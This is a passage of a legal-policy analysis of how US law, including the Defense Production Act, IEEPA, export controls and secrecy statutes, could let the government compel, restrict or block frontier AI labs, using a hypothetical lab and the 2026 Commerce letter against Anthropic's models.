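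Allocation goes further than priority because it lets officials decide who gets a company's goods, services or facilities, how much they get, and on what conditions. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. In the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used the act's broader powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. The allocation power has otherwise had very little use, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which draws on the work of James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.

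Courts have had few chances to decide how far the phrase "upon such conditions" extends. Allocation is at least meant to be temporary, since the eCFR requires each allocation order to give start and end dates.

The president can control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that meeting the defense need in any other way would disrupt civilian supplies enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Act's wording requires these findings only for control of the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as a condition for any use of Title I. The Defense Department can put its own order first without finding that anything is scarce.

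The scarcity findings are difficult to apply to AI. Tallis can copy a model at almost no cost, so the model is hard to call scarce, although the chips that run it may be. The findings are even harder to apply if officials want to keep a dangerous model off the market, because their concern is that too many people could have it. Congress wrote Title I to get goods made and delivered, so a president who wants to stop a release would do better to use another law.

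A government lawyer might try to avoid the findings by arguing that access to a model is a service, while the limit on civilian distribution mentions only materials. The wording gives this argument some support, because Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991 but not to that limit. But a court might well doubt that Congress meant to leave every service business without that protection.

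Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but prison would concern its executives. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance. If obeying an order made Tallis break contracts with other customers, the act would protect it from their claims for damages.

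### Title III: loans, purchases and subsidies

Title III offers companies financial incentives, so no lab has to take part. The president can guarantee private loans, lend directly, buy goods, promise to buy them later, or pay subsidies, if doing so expands production that national defense requires.

Congress keeps some control over larger sums. Before making loans or guarantees totaling more than $50 million, the president must notify the responsible committees in writing. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million require an act of Congress. But the president can waive such requirements in some circumstances, including a declared emergency. Trump signed a waiver for the Defense Department on February 13, 2026 (*Presidential Waiver of Statutory Requirements Pursuant to Section 303*, Federal Register, 2026).

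The government can carry over no more than $750 million of uncommitted money in the act's fund from one year to the next. A national AI project as large, relative to the economy, as the Apollo Program would spend about 200 times that amount every year. Congress can appropriate more, and has provided at least $13.1 billion since the 2020 fiscal year, including $10 billion for the pandemic. For fiscal 2027, the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the planned uses include $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

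Money on that scale could pay for a large data center, and officials could attach conditions to it. But this would give them influence only over a lab that needed the money, and the leading labs have found plenty of private investors. Title III would give the government much more influence over AI companies if those investors lost confidence.

### Title VII: information and agreements between rivals

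President Biden relied on Title VII in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. Section 4.2 required AI companies to report their training activities, the results of tests in which people tried to make their models misbehave, and information about their model weights, such as how they protected them. The companies did not have to hand over the weights themselves. Many Republicans called even these reporting requirements "overreach", and Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

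As Rozenshtein points out, the episode makes it harder for a lab to argue that the act does not apply to AI at all. But it does little to show that the government can direct a lab's work. An official who obtains safety test results under Title VII still has no power under that title to stop the model's release.

Title VII also allows voluntary agreements, which might do more than a rated order to bring the labs together. Competitors that agree to limit what they sell can break antitrust law, even when they have a good reason. Under Section 708, the president or a delegated official can convene companies to make an agreement that serves national defense. A company that acts within the agreement gains a defense against antitrust claims.

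Trump used this power in a memorandum of June 11, 2026. Citing Section 708, he found that conditions exist "which may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (Federal Register, 2026). The threat described is a shortage of capacity to make munitions, missiles and related equipment. Trump delegated to the defense secretary the authority to arrange voluntary agreements and plans of action, subject to the act's consultation and approval requirements. The memorandum does not order any company to produce anything, and it does not mention AI.

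The Washington Times (2026) reported that administration officials described the measure as a way for defense companies to work together on specific goals, such as rapid missile production, where antitrust rules might otherwise stop them. The measure would not cover AI labs that wanted to do the same for their models. For that, the president would have to make a new finding about an AI-related threat, and officials would have to negotiate a separate agreement.

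Under such an agreement, the labs could pool the results of tests for dangerous abilities, details of attempts to steal model weights, and methods of securing data centers. They could share computing power for defense research or divide the research among themselves. They could also agree to delay a dangerous type of model until all of them had better safeguards. Antitrust protection would matter most for such a delay, because rivals who agree to keep products off the market look much like an ordinary cartel. A deal to fix the price of consumer subscriptions would get no protection, because it would be unrelated to defense.

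Aschenbrenner's joint venture could start under Section 708, which would remove one legal obstacle to consolidation. But each lab would have to agree to join, and a lab that expected to win the race would have a reason to stay out.

The remaining Title VII powers would do less to put a lab under government direction. The president can recruit a reserve of industry executives who volunteer for government service in an emergency. The title also lets the government review foreign investments and block some of them. The government could use this power to stop a foreign buyer from acquiring Tallis, but not to control how its American owners run it.

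### A demand for first place in the queue

The Defense Department wants to use Tallis's current model in a military planning system. Tallis forbids all customers from using the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic had the same two restrictions when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to invoke the act against it. The department could make four increasingly severe demands of Tallis, and the legal arguments differ for each.

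At first, the department accepts Tallis's ordinary terms, including the two limits on use, and asks only that its requests be handled before anyone else's. The government's case is very strong because Section 101 explicitly gives it priority, and agencies regularly use rated orders for defense purchases, including software and information technology services.

Tallis could do little except argue about dates and quantities. If it could not deliver on time, it would have to offer the earliest date it could meet. It could also object that the department had ordered more than it needed, which the rules forbid. Neither argument would defeat a carefully written order.

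The order could still disrupt Tallis's business. Suppose its rented machines can do 100 units of work an hour, of which customers use 60 and training the next model uses 40. A rated order for 30 units would force Tallis to halve its service to other customers, cut training by three quarters, or do some of each. The department would affect Tallis's plans without deciding what the next model learns or who may use it.

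### The same model without the seller's limits

The department now asks for the same model under a contract that permits every lawful use. In Rozenshtein's analysis, the outcome depends on whether the government can compel a company to supply something it does not currently offer, and on whether a model without the usual limits is a new product or the existing product on new terms.

The government would argue that the product is unchanged, because Tallis would run the same weights on the same machines and only delete two clauses from a contract. The government's best authority for requiring this is the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as seem necessary or appropriate. The government could also use the priority power and have the Commerce Department withdraw Tallis's right to insist on its regular terms.

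Tallis would reply that its limits are part of what it sells. A security company that provides unarmed guards would be offering a different service if it provided armed ones, and Tallis has never offered anyone a model for autonomous weapons. It could add that the rules require equal terms for comparable orders, and that the department would get the same terms as everyone else. That argument would fail if Tallis had quietly given another customer a looser contract.

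Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the act applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government, which seems right from the text alone. But the clause has long gone unused, which helps Tallis. Allocation has mostly meant deciding who gets scarce goods, and a judge might hesitate to treat it as a power to rewrite a seller's rules about how customers may use a product.

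The department might also win and still get less than it wanted. If Tallis had trained the model to refuse requests about choosing human targets, the model would probably still refuse them after the contract changed.

### A retrained model

The department therefore demands that Tallis train the refusals out. The government's best argument is that the act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, and that retraining a model counts as such development. It can also argue that Section 101 covers anyone capable of performing a contract, and that nobody is better able to retrain the model than Tallis. Baker reports that Homeland Security and its disaster agency, FEMA, already read the act as letting the government make a company accept an order for something outside its usual range.

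Tallis has a good answer in the wording of the act. Congress gave the president power to make companies accept contracts "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests that it wanted to stop suppliers from evading priority by refusing orders. It did not clearly say that the government could commission a new product from an unwilling company. Baker thinks that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce Department's rules have also normally let suppliers refuse orders for items they do not sell.

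The major questions doctrine would also help Tallis, since the act is unclear on this point. The government would reply that Congress plainly authorized economic compulsion in this act. That reply is convincing for an order to deliver an existing product quickly, but much less so for an order to redesign one.

The closest comparison is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders to fill gaps in their procedures. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI dropped its better-known case in California after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court settled the question.

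The government would have a better case against Tallis than it had against Apple, because the Defense Production Act gives it an independent power to compel production and the All Writs Act did not. But both demands would make engineers build something their company had deliberately decided not to build. Rozenshtein thinks courts might resist that even under a statute that allows compulsion.

Forced retraining also raises a free speech question. The First Amendment generally stops the government from making people express views they reject. If choosing what a model will say and refuse is an editorial decision, an order to remove Tallis's refusals might compel Tallis to speak. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions about how algorithms select and arrange content are protected expression. Several justices questioned how far that principle extends, and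 legal scholars disagree about whether it covers AI training.

The government could argue that it is buying a tool. Tallis would deliver the altered model to a classified network, where no member of the public would read its answers or take them for the company's opinions. Tallis could also keep selling its ordinary model and publicly condemn the military version. These facts weaken the claim that the government had forced Tallis to express the government's message. Tallis could answer that its staff would still have to write examples and make judgments to teach a model values that they reject. That argument would be stronger if the order dictated how the model should discuss politics than if it covered only identifying vehicles in photographs.

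Tallis would have the better case against retraining. Its argument from the act's wording is stronger than its free-speech argument, and judges usually prefer to decide a case on the statute when that lets them avoid a constitutional question. Even if the government won, it could not use the priority power to stop the researchers it needed from resigning.

### The weights themselves

Finally, the department asks for a copy of the weights so that its own staff can run and alter the model. Rozenshtein discusses only the contract terms and the retraining, but many of the same rules apply here. This demand is easier to defend than retraining in one respect, because the weights already exist and Tallis could copy them without designing anything. The department could argue that it was ordering or allocating an existing item from the only company able to supply it, and it could offer to pay.

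Tallis sells access to the model but keeps the weights. It would therefore cite the rule that lets a supplier refuse an order for an item it makes only for its own use, provided it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. It could also argue that the allocation power covers only the distribution of what a company supplies to others, and that taking something the company has never offered is closer to requisition, a power that Congress let expire. The Commerce Department could withdraw the own-use exemption, but Tallis could still make the requisition argument.

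Price would also be difficult to set, because the rules require suppliers to treat rated orders like comparable ordinary orders, and there would be none. The weights might account for most of Tallis's value as a company, and a leak from the department could destroy much of it.

Tallis has the stronger case as long as it has sold only access. The rules require a supplier that has sold the kind of item ordered to accept rated orders up to the quantity it sold in the past two years, or the same share of its production if that is greater. If Tallis had licensed a copy of its weights to a cloud company, its case would be weaker, though the parties would argue about whether the license counted as a sale. A developer that sells copies of its weights would find it hard to refuse to sell one to the Defense Department.

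The government may not need to go to court to get a copy of a model it can run. It can negotiate to have the model installed on classified computers, as it has with several companies, and leave the vendor in charge of changes. A compelled transfer would also let the government alter the model without the vendor's help.

### Challenging an order, or giving in to a threat

Bullock expects that a lab facing a formal order would comply under protest, because refusal could bring criminal charges, and would immediately ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes do so within days, but until then the lab would be supplying the service under rules it thought unlawful.

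Many disputes would never reach that point. Baker notes that a possible power alone can give the government "sufficient leverage" in consultations with a company. Rozenshtein similarly argues that Hegseth's threat needed only to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Even if a lab's lawyers put the government's chance of winning at only 40%, the board might give way to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a case. The doubtful parts of the act may therefore be useful to the government as long as no court rules on them.

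### The expiry date

Most of the act is temporary. It has a sunset clause, under which its main powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and Congress has renewed provisions of the act at least 53 times since 1950. There have been at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The recent extensions have been short:

- **November 2025:** Congress revives the powers that lapsed on September 30 and extends them to January 30, 2026.
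- **December 2025:** The annual defense authorization act extends them to September 30, 2026.
- **September 2, 2026:** Trump signs a stopgap funding law that extends them to December 11, 2026.

Section 2004 of the stopgap law changes the date in the Defense Production Act's sunset clause from September 30, 2026 to December 11, 2026 and leaves the rest of the act unchanged (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. As of December 5, there was no sign of a further extension, and the act's main powers were due to lapse in six days.

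A lapse would end the president's power under the act to issue new rated orders or allocate goods, along with the Title III powers and the authority to demand information. Voluntary agreements, the review of foreign investments and the protection for companies that obey orders would continue without renewal. So would a separate power in Section 101 to give priority to work that increases domestic energy supplies, which could matter for powering data centers.

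Some military orders could also keep their priority under other laws if the Defense Production Act expired. The Commerce Department's priority system rests partly on the Selective Service Act and related statutes, and an executive order delegated those powers to the department in January 1991, during the earlier lapse. A lab that waited for the act to expire would therefore be taking a risk, and Congress might also revive the act within weeks, as it did in 2025.

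The act has bipartisan support. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced the December 2025 renewal with Senator Tim Scott, a Republican (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*, 2025). The brief extensions seem to reflect Congress's habit of attaching the act to larger bills more than any wish to abolish it.

### H.R. 7688

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would revise the Defense Production Act and renew it for five years. In June, Davidson (2026) offered a version as an addition to the annual defense bill in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*. The table compares the current act with the bill, using that version and the Congressional Research Service's account.

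| Subject | Current act | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a Title I order | "Necessary or appropriate" for national defense | "Necessary" for national defense |
| Control of civilian distribution | Scarcity findings, with no fixed time limit | Scarcity findings and a declared emergency, for one year plus up to 180 days |
| Maximum fine under Title I | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Title III threshold for notifying Congress | $50 million | $100 million |
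| Purchases and subsidies above the threshold | An act of Congress, unless waived | Notice to Congress |
| Cap on carried-over funds | $750 million | $2 billion |
| Expiry of the main powers | December 11, 2026 | September 30, 2031 |

Davidson's version of the bill would let the president use Title I to control general civilian distribution only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The condition appears in the subsection on that power, beside the scarcity findings. On a literal reading, the Defense Department could still send Tallis a rated order for its own use without any emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes the condition more broadly, as a limit on all use of Title I. Sponsors who wanted to restrict every Title I order would need to move the condition.

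Even if all of Title I required a national emergency, the labs might not be much better protected, because a president can declare one by signing a proclamation. Deleting "or appropriate" from "necessary or appropriate" could matter more in court. Tallis could then argue that a military model without its usual limits would be convenient for the department but not necessary, especially if a rival lab had already agreed to supply one.

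The bill would also help the government by letting agencies waive or revise regulations, perhaps including the rules that let a supplier refuse an order, to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. But software bought with the act's money would have to be a standard commercial product, unless none was available, practicable or cheaper. Officials would therefore have a reason to buy the model Tallis already sells before paying for a special one. The bill would also limit the use of the act's money to buy shares.

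The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to 0 on April 15, 2026, but as of August 13 nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The September stopgap included none of the House bill's reforms. A longer renewal could still pass as part of the annual defense bill, as the December 2025 extension did.

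## Emergency economic powers, export controls and secrecy laws

Several laws are better suited than the Defense Production Act to keeping an AI model off the market. The most important are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the government used against Anthropic in June 2026. Both are much more useful for blocking a lab's actions than for directing them, although a government that can stop a company's sales can also bargain for changes.

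### How IEEPA works

IEEPA lets the president interfere with foreign dealings during an emergency. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the ruling that struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, goes through the conditions:

1. The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy.
2. The threat must come mainly from outside the United States.
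3. The president must declare a national emergency.
4. The order must concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, or a transaction involving such property.

The president may then investigate the dealings, freeze them during the investigation, or regulate, cancel or forbid them. The law also contains the words "direct and compel". A person who willfully disobeys can go to prison for up to 20 years, compared with one year under Title I of the Defense Production Act.

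The first three conditions seldom constrain a president. Declaring an emergency takes only a signature, and dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. If the president objects, Congress can end an emergency only with enough votes to override a veto. The requirement that the threat come from abroad might be slightly harder to meet for AI. Chinese theft of model weights plainly qualifies, but the danger that an American lab will lose control of its own system does not. A president worried about loss of control would probably cite Chinese theft to justify the declaration.

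The fourth condition gives a lab more protection. Suppose an Abu Dhabi fund owns 3% of Tallis, the hypothetical lab from earlier, and a German bank uses Tallis's model. The president could freeze the fund's shares, forbid it to buy more, or order Tallis to stop serving the bank. The power would also cover a chipmaker's sale to a buyer in the Gulf. The president would find it much harder to use the power over Tallis's next training run, because American staff will carry it out on machines in Texas owned by an American cloud company.

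If a government lawyer argued that the fund's 3% gives a foreigner an interest in everything Tallis does, a court would have good reason to reject the argument. A shareholder owns shares but has no title to the company's machines. If 3% were enough, IEEPA would cover almost every large company on the American stock market. The Treasury, which administers most IEEPA sanctions, defines "interest" broadly enough to include indirect ones, but its sanctions rules automatically freeze a company's property only when sanctioned people own at least half of the company.

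President Biden's October 2023 order on AI also limited its use of IEEPA to foreign dealings. It used the act to begin work on a rule that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, and it relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports from the American labs themselves.

The government has made some use of its power to "direct and compel." To settle the Iran hostage crisis, it ordered American banks to transfer frozen Iranian assets, and the Supreme Court upheld the settlement in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Those orders concerned foreign-owned property that the banks held. A similar order could make Tallis hand over the Abu Dhabi fund's shares or close a foreign customer's account. Ordering Tallis to retrain its model would go far beyond that.

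IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", such as books, films and news reports. Congress added this exemption in 1988 to protect the exchange of ideas, and federal judges relied partly on it in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that an AI model and its answers may qualify too. The government could plausibly reply that Treasury rules have long limited the exemption to material that already exists when the parties make their deal, whereas a model generates its answer only after the customer asks a question. The model's weights do exist beforehand, but it would be odd to treat a file that can be used to break into computers as a publication.

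### The ruling against the emergency tariffs

Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used IEEPA to tax imports from nearly every country. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

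All six justices in the majority agreed on the reading of the statute. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, and raising revenue is not among them. When Congress wants to let a president set tariffs, it says so and usually limits their size or duration. No earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century of existence. The power to "regulate" also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the word could hardly include taxation. (The same constitutional rule may cause problems for the government's share of revenue from some chip exports.)

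Only Chief Justice John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, the rule that vast powers need clear authorization from Congress. They rejected a general exception to the doctrine for emergency laws and, at least for tariffs, an exception for foreign affairs. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented.

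The Regulatory Review concludes that the major questions doctrine now looks more tenuous. That seems right, especially since Justice Barrett described it in a separate opinion as an ordinary way of reading words in context, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. A lab would be unwise to build its whole case on the doctrine, but it could try to win on the statute's text, which is mainly how the tariff challengers won six votes.

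The ruling probably does little to protect Tallis's foreign business. The U.S. Supreme Court treated blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as normal uses of IEEPA, in contrast to tariffs, and it declined to define the outer limits of the president's power to regulate imports. An order to stop serving Chinese customers would therefore be fairly likely to hold up in court. A demand for a tenth of what Tallis earned from those customers would look much more like a tax.

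An order to halt a training run in Texas would be much more doubtful. Tallis could argue that the order involved no foreign interest and that no president had ever used IEEPA this way. The lack of precedent counted heavily against the tariffs. The government's best argument would be that the order was foreign policy, where the dissenting justices wanted to give presidents more room, but it would still need to explain what was foreign about the training run.

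### Export controls on chips and model weights

The government can impose export controls without declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a license to send goods, software or "technology" abroad, and can refuse to grant one. "Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The bureau can base the requirement on the product type, country, buyer or intended use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the bureau's decisions from the usual procedures for public comment and the usual way of challenging an agency in court. A company that sues may therefore have to argue that the bureau went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

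Export controls reach chips most easily, because chips are physical objects that have to cross a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, before the public could comment. It requires licenses to send advanced chips to foreign data centers that supply significant computing power remotely to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It also requires licenses for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials think buyers are more likely to pass chips on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that American companies building in those five countries do not need the second kind of license if they meet reporting rules.

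Model weights are harder to control because anyone who has them can send them over the internet, but export control law fits them fairly well. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration put weights on the control list for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which few if any models had then reached. The rule also limited how many chips most countries could buy.

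The rule never had any practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. The administration did not formally rescind it until the November 2026 rule. No general control on model weights has replaced it, but Commerce can restrict a particular company's weights by letter.

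The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that it now needs a license for a certain export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect immediately and often come before a public rule.

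Export controls can also apply inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. If Commerce controlled Tallis's weights, the company's engineers on temporary work visas would need a license to handle them, and Tallis might have to reorganize whole teams. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

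### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Commerce used one of these letters against a frontier model. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter required a license to send Fable 5 or Mythos 5 abroad or to release either model to a foreign national. Anthropic shut the models off for Americans too because it could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign.

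The legal basis was rather weak. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. It did not say what military intelligence use the models had enabled. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which probably fits better.

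It is unclear whether a person who uses a model online has received an export. The deemed export rule covers the "release" of technology or source code, but a customer who types a question and gets an answer doesn't see the model's weights, design or code. The Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone was not a release, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

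Commerce could reply in two ways. It could point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of copying its models' abilities this way, which makes it awkward for the company to say that access reveals nothing. Commerce could also argue, in a reply Rozenshtein discusses, that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for a tool used in cyberattacks. This could justify controls on dangerous answers, but it justifies a ban on all foreign use only if the model's safeguards fail to block those answers.

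Congress and Commerce have both acted as if current law does not cover remote use. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Commerce's November rule has "remote access" in its title but works by licensing the chips that go into a data center. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, said the June letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

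Anthropic obeyed the order but publicly disagreed with it. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, sued the government on June 23 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It argued that using a model is not an export and that Fable counts as informational material. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left Legion with much less to gain from the suit.

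Commerce began withdrawing the controls on June 26, when it let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, it lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

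Lutnick got Anthropic to promise cooperation on future models because he could keep its current ones off the market, though export law gave him no obvious way to order that cooperation. This is the best evidence against a sharp division between the power to stop a lab and the power to direct it. However, the promises were fairly general and fall far short of letting officials choose what Anthropic trains next. The threat of blocking sales would also be weaker against a lab that used its best model only for its own research, since it would have no sales of that model to lose.

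Using the power hurt the government too. American security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to have its own AI. If the government shut off models every few months, foreign customers would have a good reason to buy elsewhere.

### Why a lab probably could not leave the country

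*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the executive branch could use existing law to stop a lab from moving abroad to avoid these controls.

An AI lab that moved its headquarters to Toronto but kept renting computers in Texas would still depend on businesses that obey American law. To escape the US government's influence, it would need to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights.

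Export controls could keep a developer's chips in the United States if it tried to move abroad. Shipping a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner keeps it. The Commerce Department currently requires no license for some friendly countries, but the June letter shows that it can impose a new requirement in an afternoon. The president could then use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to block transfers of money and intellectual property, since any move abroad would involve foreign banks, landlords or governments. Redwood Research expects courts to accept the loss of American control over frontier AI as an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The law requires the threat to come from abroad, so the president would have a stronger case if the order named a foreign government that might get the technology.

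A frontier lab would find it almost impossible to leave the United States in secret. Smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a lab would need to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know the plan, and any bank, cloud company or shipping firm that helped could face prosecution.

The lab could also abandon its American property and start again elsewhere. Its staff could probably leave with their own savings, but the new company would lose American investors and any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. It would also struggle to buy chips, because the government could threaten to deny American equipment and software to any manufacturer that supplied it. Unless the lab was already far ahead, its rivals would overtake it while it rebuilt.

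Redwood Research thinks a president would want to use these powers. It compares the announcement to Lockheed Martin saying it was moving to Canada. A move to an ally would cause more diplomatic trouble, but the United States has threatened allies before, for example to make them enforce its chip restrictions against China.

The argument is very strong against a sudden departure but somewhat weaker against a slow one. A lab could put each new data center and research team abroad while remaining an American company. Google DeepMind already has its headquarters in London, although its owner is in California. Biden's Diffusion Rule would have made some companies keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, but that requirement is gone. Redwood Research expects a gradual move to provoke a backlash too, and the lab would probably still need American banks and chips afterward.

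If Redwood Research is right, labs cannot credibly threaten to leave the country when they negotiate with the government, which makes gradual control easier. It also means a president could stop a lab from leaving well before being able to seize it, since seizure would need authority from Congress, but the lab would still decide what to train.

### Secrecy orders and classification

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention secret when someone applies to patent it. If a defense agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor not to disclose the invention. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. About 6,000 such orders were in force in the early 2020s. Inventors can claim compensation for losses the order causes. If they violate it, they can lose the patent and the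 right to compensation, and can go to prison for up to two years.

Patent secrecy orders are poorly suited to AI because the power begins with a patent application. Labs protect their most valuable training methods mainly by keeping them secret, and nobody patents model weights. An order might stop Tallis from publishing a new chip design that it had tried to patent, but could not stop it from releasing a model.

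Classification can restrict more of a lab's work, but only when the lab works with the government. Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had someone produce it. Tallis's ordinary research meets none of these conditions, however dangerous it may be. If Tallis trains a military model under a classified contract, officials can classify the results and keep uncleared staff away from them, so each such contract increases the government's power to keep the lab's work secret. Officials could also try to classify their own tests of Tallis's commercial model, but Tallis could still sell the model.

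### Nuclear secrets and communications networks

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 contains the main exception to the rule that private research starts out public. It restricts "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, no matter who produced it, so lawyers often call such information "born secret". In 1979, the government persuaded a judge to block the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the article was based on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the restriction violates the First Amendment.

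The act could cover a nuclear weapon design that Tallis's model produced, and the government might get a court order to stop Tallis from distributing a model that readily gave out such designs. It does not cover AI in general. A model that is excellent at hacking or designing viruses contains no nuclear data, so applying the act to it would ignore the act's definitions. Congress could write a similar law for AI research, but that law would raise the free speech problem from 1979 on a larger scale, since many more people publish work on AI than on hydrogen bombs.

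Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities, or put the government in charge of them and pay the owners, after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The president can do the same with radio stations after proclaiming only a national emergency. The Act predates the internet, but it defines wire communication to include the equipment and services involved in sending messages by wire, so section 706 plausibly covers the cables and network equipment that connect Tallis to its customers.

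Of the laws in this group, Section 706 comes closest to letting officials run something directly, but they would be running the network. A data center sends messages, but it mostly does calculation, and a court would probably hesitate to call a training run communication. Closing the network would cut off Tallis's customers, and perhaps those of many other companies on the same cables. That would be a crude way to stop one model, and because Section 706 requires a war or a threat of war, it would be hard to use in an ordinary dispute.

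| Power | Trigger | What it can stop | What it can compel | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a mainly foreign threat | Foreign investment, foreign sales, transfers of money and weights abroad | Transfers of foreign-owned property; records | Needs a foreign interest; exempts informational materials |
| Export controls | A Commerce Department rule or letter | Exports of chips and weights; access to weights by foreign staff | License conditions; wider promises only by bargaining | Online use of a model may not be an export |
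| Patent secrecy | A patent application that worries a defense agency | Publication of the invention | Silence from the inventor | Does not reach trade secrets or weights |
| Classification | Information that the government owns, controls or commissioned | Disclosure, and access by uncleared staff | Security rules for people who accept classified work | Does not reach independent private research |
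| Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons or materials, whoever produced it | Disclosure of the data | Protection of the data | Excludes most AI; untested against the First Amendment |
| Communications Act, Section 706 | War or a threat of war for wires; any national emergency for radio | Network connections | Government operation of networks, with payment | Probably does not cover model training |

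## Taking over a lab outright: the law, the price and past seizures

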